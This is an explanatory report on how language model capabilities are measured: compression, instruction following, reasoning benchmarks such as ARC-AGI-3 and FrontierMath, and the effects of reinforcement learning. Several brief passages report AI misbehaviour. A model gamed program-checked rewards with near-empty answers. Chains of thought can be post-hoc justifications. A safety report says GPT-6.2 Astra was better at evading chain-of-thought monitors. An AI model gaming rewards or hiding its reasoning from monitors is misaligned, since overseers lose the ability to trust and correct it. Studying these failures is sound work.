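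One reply is that file compressors exploit only the easy patterns in text. On Wikipedia, gzip needs about 2.6 bits per character, while Chinchilla needs about 0.7. Many of the early gains in compression come from spelling and repetition, but to predict the word after "The capital of Australia is", a model must have learned that the capital is Canberra. This is a good reason to expect strong compressors of varied text to have other abilities, and Huang and colleagues' results support that expectation.

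But an average over a whole text barely reflects abilities that the text rarely requires. Suppose that predicting one word in 10,000 requires difficult reasoning, and a better model saves 5 bits on each such word. Its average falls by only 0.0005 bits per word, which another model could match by predicting commas slightly better.

Comparing models by loss per token can also mislead, because the loss depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. *Parameter Golf* (2026), which describes a contest to build small models that compress well, gives averages of about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. Two models that use these tokenisers and compress text equally well, to 1.2 bits per byte, would have losses of about 2.0 and 3.1 nats per token. Measuring bits per byte or per character removes this problem.

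Compression scores from different texts can't be converted to a common scale. A contract full of standard clauses is easier to predict than a poem, and a model may have memorised a famous speech. Researchers therefore need to test all the models on the same new text, with the same amount of preceding text, as Huang and colleagues did.

Tools can also change the result. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) used a small language model to compress text in which each line ran backwards. The model needed 2.877 bits per byte on its own, but 0.742 with a tool that reversed the lines. Its weights were the same, so a compression score for the model alone can't measure what it could do in a better harness.

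Another difficulty is that most people use models trained beyond the base stage. Huang and colleagues tested only base models because later training makes a model predict answers to users' requests instead of arbitrary text. This training may also be why Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor largely separate from reasoning. Other properties may be more informative for models trained this way. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measured how much information models' internal representations contain about human preferences, and found a correlation of 0.76 with benchmark performance across 47 models.

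A developer can turn a base model into a good assistant and then train it on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. These steps can greatly improve the model's benchmark scores while its bits per character on ordinary web pages stay the same or rise.

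## Instruction following

Developers turn a base model into an assistant mostly by training it to follow instructions. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction following as satisfying the explicit constraints on a response while still doing the task the response is for. If a user asks for a summary of a contract in three sentences without legal jargon, the model has to summarize the contract, stop after three sentences and avoid the jargon.

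Instruction following is different from knowing the answer. A model that replies "Sydney" when a user asks for the capital of Australia in one word has followed the instruction but got the fact wrong. Instruction following is also different from guessing what the user didn't say. Someone who asks for a restaurant near the station probably wants one that is open, but working that out is part of being helpful, which Hendrycks and Mazeika list separately on the x-risk sheet. A model that refuses a request may still be able to follow it, so a test of the capability should use requests that models don't normally refuse.

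### From human examples to automatic checks

Google's FLAN was an early success. Its developers fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 tasks, each described by an instruction in ordinary language. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), FLAN then beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds it had not trained on.

OpenAI added human preferences to the training of InstructGPT. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of good answers that people had written. People then rated the model's own answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that highly rated outputs become more likely. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The smaller model followed instructions better, though it presumably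 contained much less knowledge.

Developers now automate much of the scoring. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, uses 13,000 conversations, each with a short list of requirements for the final answer. A program checks the mechanical ones, such as the number of paragraphs or a forbidden word. Another language model judges the rest, such as whether the answer respects a preference the user stated several turns earlier. The recipe leaves out desirable but optional properties because rewarding them adds noise and encourages long answers.

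Other teams use longer lists. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 training prompts. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a language model generates the criteria, and a second, specially trained model checks the answers. Kutomanov reports that this method raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the accompanying benchmark by 6.7 points.

Checking instruction following only by program can reward poor answers. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with rewards only for constraints that a program could verify. After 180 training steps, the model earned the maximum reward, but its median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and some answers contained little more than the words the program checked for. After 390 steps, the median was 18 words. This didn't happen when the reward also covered the content of the answer.

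### Whether the training adds ability

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023) reported good results from fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities while learning to predict text, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) groups the arguments for this view. Some supporters point to how few examples a model needs, and others to how few of its weights have to change. Still others argue that controlling how a model generates text can adapt it without further training.

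Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the format is right. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier research in which style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve with more data. This is consistent with the paper's own experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, in which a little fine-tuning taught the model the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

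*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* makes the dispute more precise by measuring the length of the program needed to get good performance from a given model. Its results suggest that the base model can often already perform well but needs a long program to do so, and that after further training a far shorter program is enough. On this account, training for instruction following mainly makes existing abilities easier to use.

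Part of the disagreement is about the word "capability". If it means what a model can do when users set it up as well as they can, then whether instruction training adds a capability depends on whether fine-tuning counts as setup. The training does add something for a user who can only type prompts, because that user can't get the base model's hidden abilities out. It may add very little for a company that has the model's weights and a thousand good examples to fine-tune it on.

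LIMA's result is also easier to believe for ordinary requests than for exact ones. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with 8 billion parameters on tens of thousands of prompts with checkable constraints. Its success rate on unfamiliar constraints about individual words, such as which letters they start with, rose from 7% to 48%. The assistant already knew how to format an answer, so it must have learned something else, perhaps how to keep track of what it had written.

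### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint that a program can check. A prompt in its style might be: "Explain how a bicycle stays upright. Use at most 60 words, mention the word 'wheel' at least twice and do not use commas." The program counts the words and the mentions of "wheel" and searches for commas. An answer with 52 words, two mentions of "wheel" and one comma satisfies two of the three constraints. It gets 67% if the tester scores each constraint separately, and 0% if the tester scores the whole prompt, which requires meeting all three.

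IFEval's program would give the answer "wheel wheel" full marks because it doesn't check whether the answer explains anything. The benchmark therefore covers only half of Goldstein and colleagues' definition.

IFEval also no longer separates good models from one another. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed a score of 95.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B in June 2026. Pyatkin and colleagues note that even models with 2 billion parameters had passed 80% by 2025. They suspected that developers had trained on IFEval's types of constraint, and built IFBench to check. It has 300 prompts, based on real user conversations, and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

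Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, or learning the particular constraints in a test instead of the general skill. But they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so their difficulty may explain some of the gap. A separate experiment is stronger evidence for overfitting. Models that had practised a constraint with one range of numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models that had practised with that lower range.

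### Many instructions at once

Small error rates add up when a prompt has many constraints. If a model meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all ten with a probability of:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

With 80 such constraints, the probability of meeting all of them is below 2%. To get half of its answers completely right, the model would have to meet each constraint about 99.1% of the time.

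Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules at once. Five rules were always included and covered the length, first word, closing sentence, number of paragraphs, and exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows how often four of the models followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
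|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

These rates fall faster than they would if failures were independent. Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 93.8% of essays with ten rules, so with forty it should have done so in about 0.938⁴, or 77%. It did so in only 24%, although the added rules were simpler on average than the five fixed ones. The rules may interfere with each other, since having to include dozens of required words makes it harder to keep to the length. Eliav's study has not been peer reviewed, and real system prompts rarely consist of word lists, so performance may not collapse at the same number of rules in real use.

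Kutomanov tried to measure how many instructions a model can follow at once, separately from how difficult the writing is. His rules each replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so they are equally simple and a program can compute the correct result. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow about 37 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

Tests with realistic instructions usually need a language model as judge, which adds another source of error. Kutomanov describes an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a judge model passed 65.7% of the answers and a program passed only 21.3%.

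### Scores that don't follow the general ranking

xAI's Grok 4.3 has the highest score, 83.3%, in Artificial Analysis's undated ranking, *IFBench Benchmark*. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute that created IFBench, compared earlier IFBench scores with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

| Model | IFBench | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 60 |
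| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | between 54.3% and 58.6% | 57 |

Three models with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index differ by about 20 points on IFBench, even though Artificial Analysis had added IFBench to the index the year before. IFBench scores also cluster by developer, which suggests that they depend on how each company trains its models. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training for programming or tool use.

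Results from four leading models can't establish how well IFBench predicts other scores across the whole range from weak models to strong ones. But someone choosing between leading models would learn little about their general ability from IFBench.

The result can also depend on how the tester words the constraints. Goldstein and colleagues asked models to draft documents with either separate constraints for each section or constraints on the whole document. With separate constraints, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 0.59. With constraints on the whole document, both scored 0.71. The number of constraints did not explain the larger model's drop.

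### A limit on other scores

Because a model needs to follow instructions to show its other abilities, its score on a benchmark is roughly:

score = share of answers the model knows × share it gives in the required form

If a model can answer 90% of a test's questions correctly but gives only half of those answers in the required form, it scores 45%. Training that raises the share in the required form to 99% nearly doubles the score, to 89%. Perfect compliance would then add only one more point.

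This would explain why early and recent experiments on transfer look so different. FLAN's developers started from a model that had never learned to follow instructions, and its scores on unfamiliar tasks rose sharply, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues started from an already competent assistant. The table shows that assistant's scores before and after training on checkable constraints.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
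|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| Mixed difficult tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Quality of chat answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The model became much better at meeting constraints and no better at anything else. The quality of its chat answers fell, probably because it now put constraints ahead of the task. The gains transferred weakly even to other tests of instruction following. When Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on Pyatkin and colleagues' data, its score rose 16 points on IFBench but fell 1.8 points on AdvancedIF, where the instructions are more complex.

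A model can also do well on these tests and badly on others. Pyatkin and colleagues gave the same kind of training to a Qwen base model that had not been trained as an assistant. It scored 87.8% on IFEval and 53.7% on IFBench, where it beat most leading models of the time, but only 15.3% on school arithmetic. They attribute the low score to the lack of assistant training, so the model may have had more arithmetic ability than it showed. Even so, its high instruction-following scores did not mean that it could use that ability.

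Instructions can also interfere with the task itself. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment in which a requirement on the answer's form lowered one model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 93% to 27%.

### Whether longer reasoning weakens compliance

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that training models to do this could make them worse at following instructions. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three checkable constraints, such as answering in Chinese or without commas. The best of 23 reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of the problems.

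Fu and colleagues also trained several models to reason. One with 7 billion parameters improved from 13.6% to 32.8% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, but the share of MathIF problems on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.6%. For a similar model that already specialised in mathematics, the share fell from 9.8% to 8.6%, a difference of five problems.

Models broke more constraints when they reasoned for longer, but difficulty could explain this, because hard problems take longer to solve and models also broke more constraints on them. Fu and colleagues therefore changed the length directly, training a small model with a limit of about 1,000 tokens per response and again with a limit of about 8,000. With the longer limit, the model met every constraint on fewer MathIF problems (14.3% versus 19.0%) but scored higher in mathematics (39.8% versus 28.7%).

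Long reasoning may leave the instruction too far from the answer. In support of this, repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%. However, the share of problems the model solved correctly fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) made a cleaner comparison, using models that can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Three of four Tencent Hunyuan models improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points, and the fourth stayed the same. Larger changes in both directions partly cancel out in these averages. Reasoning helped with constraints that require counting or coordinating parts of an answer, and hurt with those that require an exact form, such as ending with a particular phrase. Senthil Kumar defined these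 groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Much of the harm disappeared when comparing answers of similar length.

The Qwen3 models date from 2025, so this comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of newer models. Reasoning models have some of the best IFBench scores in 2026, including 82.9% for Grok 4.20 and 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. A model can therefore reason at length and still follow instructions well, although these models might score even higher with their reasoning switched off.

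Models are much worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open models on instructions such as which language to reason in, and fewer than a quarter of the reasoning texts complied. *Think Fast* (2026) tested what leading models could do without writing out any reasoning, but some reasoned at length despite being told not to. Where more than 5% of a model's answers on a benchmark broke the rule, the researchers reran the test with software that forced the output into a fixed structure. Otherwise, the prohibited reasoning could have raised the scores.

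## Reasoning

Reasoning means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that support it. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the starting points are true. If every train on a line stops at Leeds, and this train is on that line, it will stop at Leeds. Induction is drawing a general rule from specific cases. A commuter who has caught forty late trains may conclude that trains on the line usually run late. Abduction is choosing the explanation that best fits the evidence. A commuter who finds the platform empty and the departure board dark may conclude that the station has closed for the night. Inductive and abductive conclusions can be wrong even when every observation is right.

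A correct answer can come from memory instead of reasoning. Suppose two students are asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One remembers from a book that the answer is 5,050. The other notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and multiplies. Both get full marks, but a teacher could tell them apart by asking for the sum from 1 to 137, because hardly anyone has memorised that it is 9,453.

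### How current models reason

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Writing the steps down helps because a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question. Each layer of the network works on the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many operations the network can carry out in sequence for each token.

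Suppose a network has 80 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. If the calculation needs 200 steps in sequence, the model can't finish it before producing its next token. But if it writes down the intermediate result after 70 steps, it can read that result back and use all its layers again for the next 70. Real networks can sometimes avoid the limit by finding a shortcut or doing several steps in parallel.

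Total computation also grows with the number of tokens a model writes. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore performs about 14 billion operations for a one-token answer, and about a thousand times as many if it writes 1,000 tokens first.

Developers improve these chains through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For programming tasks, the program runs tests on the code. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to grade the steps, which saves work, but a faulty chain that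 happens to end in the right answer gets the full reward.

A common version of the method compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the successes. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

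Users can also have a model use more computation to answer, by letting it write a longer chain of thought or make several attempts. Many models have a reasoning effort setting for this purpose.

### Unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI tests are based on Chollet's definition of intelligence and use puzzles in which factual knowledge helps little. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. This is mainly induction, and the solver gets all the evidence at once. *Leaderboard*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, calls this ability passive fluid intelligence.

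ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The solver has to find out what each action does, guess the aim of the game and achieve it. The score depends on how many actions the solver needs compared with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

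Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from almost zero to near-perfect within months. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) gives 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
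|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. Its best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

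The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because they all work under the same conditions. The 99.9% score is a better measure of what Astra can do when its users set it up to do its best. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake, but according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

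OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra's release. OpenAI found that preserving private reasoning and summarising old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support it. A solver that forgets its conclusions after every move has to work out the game again each time, so a low score may reflect its memory more than its reasoning.

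ARC Prize reports that Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for the rules of each game. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Research mathematics

FrontierMath requires a great deal of knowledge as well as reasoning. Its problems are original, and Tier 4, the hardest set, covers research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest problems can take a specialist several days. A model can write up to a million tokens and run its own code before it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number.

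GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems, or 13%, in one of the runs described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, which means it missed one problem.

The last of these scores is on a corrected version of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50. If the answer key had been wrong for all 19, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the old set. Some of the rise from 38% to 98% may therefore come from the corrections, but they can't account for all of it.

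FrontierMath's scoring doesn't require a proof. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone judged that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to two of his problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another problem author suspected that models failed his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. A model can score well by finding answers without fully supporting them, which falls short of reasoning in the strict sense.

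*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a stricter test, with 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each solution must be a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two, or 3%. The gap between 98% and 3% mostly reflects the difficulty of the problems, which no mathematician had solved either.

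### Transfer from mathematics to other tasks

A model could get better at mathematics without getting better at anything else. Huan, Li and colleagues tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) by training copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model on mathematics alone.

Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The examples were solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that had correct final answers. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table shows some of the results. The fine-tuned model in it is the one that learned from long chains of thought.

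| Benchmark | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning for agents (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
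| Instruction following (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the science score by 15 points and the programming score by 11. Supervised fine-tuning raised the science score nearly as much but lowered the programming score and did much more damage elsewhere. The two methods produced similar results in mathematics, so a mathematics benchmark alone would not have revealed the difference.

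Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each benchmark, they divide the gain by the base model's score, then average these relative gains within each group of benchmarks:

transferability index = average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics × 100%

The model trained by reinforcement learning has a reported index of 79.6% for other reasoning tasks and 29.3% for tasks that need little reasoning. Each figure depends heavily on one benchmark where the base model did very badly. On ACPBench, the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of only about 15% for other reasoning tasks. The index for tasks that need little reasoning falls to about 5% without CoQA.

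These low starting scores probably reflect the trouble base models usually have with answer format, and supervised fine-tuning raised the ACPBench score even more than reinforcement learning did. The same problem may explain some of the losses. HaluEval consists largely of yes-or-no judgements, so guessing would get about half of them right. The fine-tuned model's score of 2.3 probably means that it rarely answered in the required format, not that it could no longer recognise made-up claims.

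The gains in science and programming are better evidence of transfer, because the base model already scored reasonably well in both. They would be even more convincing if the experiment had started from a competent assistant. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained such an assistant to follow instructions, its other scores hardly improved.

Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not show similar gains elsewhere, but across different sizes and designs, gains transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in fine-tuned ones. One explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it changes the model less than copying another model's style does.

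Measurements of the models' internal activity partly support this. On mathematics problems, the activity shifted by 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and by 19.2 after fine-tuning on long chains of thought. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2), although the average scores were 53.2 and 21.1. The size of the shift therefore can't by itself explain why only one model kept its other abilities.

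### New ability or greater reliability

Improved scores after reinforcement learning may mean that a model can solve new problems, or that it now solves more consistently the ones it could already solve sometimes. Yue and colleagues tried to separate these with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

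pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its average success rate is 26% with one attempt, but 96% with 128 attempts, because it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. Training raises its success rate on A to 95% and lowers its success rate on B to zero. Its average is now 47.5% with one attempt and 50% with 128. The model has improved greatly by the usual measure, which is success with one attempt, but it can solve fewer problems.

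Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers checked 25 of the hardest school arithmetic problems that the base model solved and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them.

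They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, didn't produce new reasoning abilities, but that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's chains of thought, did. A distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts the two were given. Together with Huan and colleagues' results, this suggests that copying a stronger model can extend what a model can do in mathematics while harming its performance elsewhere.

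Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 score doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it can make the model repeat a few solutions and stop finding others.

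Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its score on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, its score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

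A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time. The experiment with selected problems is therefore stronger evidence than the individual problems that became solvable, but it covers only one small model.

Cai and colleagues tested five models and found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. They then tried three rounds in which each model first studied a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, and then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The result shows that a small amount of teaching can help a lot, but not that reinforcement learning finds new methods unaided.

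The disagreement has narrowed since 2025. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) still describes one camp that thinks reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills and another that thinks it adds new ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that both can be right, because training mainly improves reliability where the base model already succeeds but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's ability. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), there is evidence that models learn to combine existing skills, but it is unclear whether they can learn completely new ones.

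Greater reliability alone can let a model solve problems that were practically impossible for it before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, without teaching it any new kind of step, it will solve the problem about 12% of the time.

Reliability is also what matters to most users. A base model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. A programmer can find it by running a good set of tests, but a patient asking about a drug interaction has no similar way to check the answers.

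Most of these experiments used open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters and short training runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model, so their results can't show how the leading models of 2026 acquired their abilities.

A system can also reason without being generally capable. A conventional theorem prover can carry out a chain of thousands of valid deductions, but it can't summarise a letter. Huan and colleagues found transfer in models that already have broad knowledge and can apply better reasoning to it.

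### Altered problems and leaked answers

If a model has memorised the solution to a problem, changing the problem should lower its score. Testers can change the numbers, add an irrelevant fact or replace a familiar rule. In base 9, for example, 27 + 15 is 43, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. A model that answers 42 has added in base 10 instead. But a lower score is clear evidence of memorisation only if the altered problems are no harder than the originals, and most people would also find base 9 harder.

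Reinforcement learning can also teach shortcuts. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on two tasks, scheduling activities and finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. In the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the longest rising sequence has three numbers. A reward that checks only the length would also reward a model for guessing a typical length. The study found limits to how well such training generalised, but its results may not apply to other tasks or larger models.

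Astra's score is strong evidence that current models do more than repeat familiar solutions. ARC Prize hasn't published the games behind it, so no model could have memorised a strategy for them from the internet. But a model that reasons well about new problems may still get a slightly changed old one wrong, because the resemblance triggers a memorised answer. Success on entirely new games doesn't rule this out.

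Contamination is a particular concern with FrontierMath because OpenAI funded it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not access, the opposite of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

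Leaked answers are even less likely to explain Astra's result. At least 13 of the 20 withheld problems must have remained in the set after the correction, and Astra missed only one problem in the whole set. Unless OpenAI has since gained access to more of the withheld problems, Astra also solved nearly all of them.

The objection is stronger against the studies of transfer and reliability, most of which used Qwen models. Huang and colleagues had found signs that earlier Qwen models trained on mathematics benchmark questions. If a base model has partly memorised a solution, it may well produce it once in 256 attempts. This would make the base model look more capable than it is, and so understate what reinforcement learning added. Checking that the chain of thought is correct doesn't rule this out, because the model may have memorised the steps too.

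### Written steps and the actual computation

A chain of thought does not record what happens inside the network. A model may settle on an answer early and then write a plausible justification, and training that rewards only the final answer does not discourage this. Researchers can test for this by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the steps contain, the steps probably didn't produce it.

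A high score on FrontierMath still means the model got the answers right, even if its written steps don't show how. When a problem needs more sequential operations than the network has layers, the model must use the text for some of the computation, though perhaps not in the way the wording suggests. On easier problems, the model can find the answer without writing out steps, so its written explanation is a less reliable guide to how it got there.

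The concern still applies to the newest models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the model was better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. A model that can keep its intentions out of its chain of thought may also be able to keep out some of its reasoning.

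## Planning

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. Someone moving a piano out of a third-floor flat is planning when she works out which door must come off first. Researchers wrote planning programs decades before language models existed, so they already had an exact way to state a planning problem and a program that can check any answer.

### States, actions and goals

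The standard form is classical planning. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, describe a classical planning problem as consisting of:

- a starting state, which lists everything that is true at the beginning;
- a set of actions, each with preconditions (facts that must be true before the action is possible) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false);
- a goal, which lists the facts that must be true at the end.

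In classical planning, a plan is valid if every action is possible when it is taken and the goal is true after the last one. Nothing happens by chance, which makes classical planning simpler than most everyday planning.

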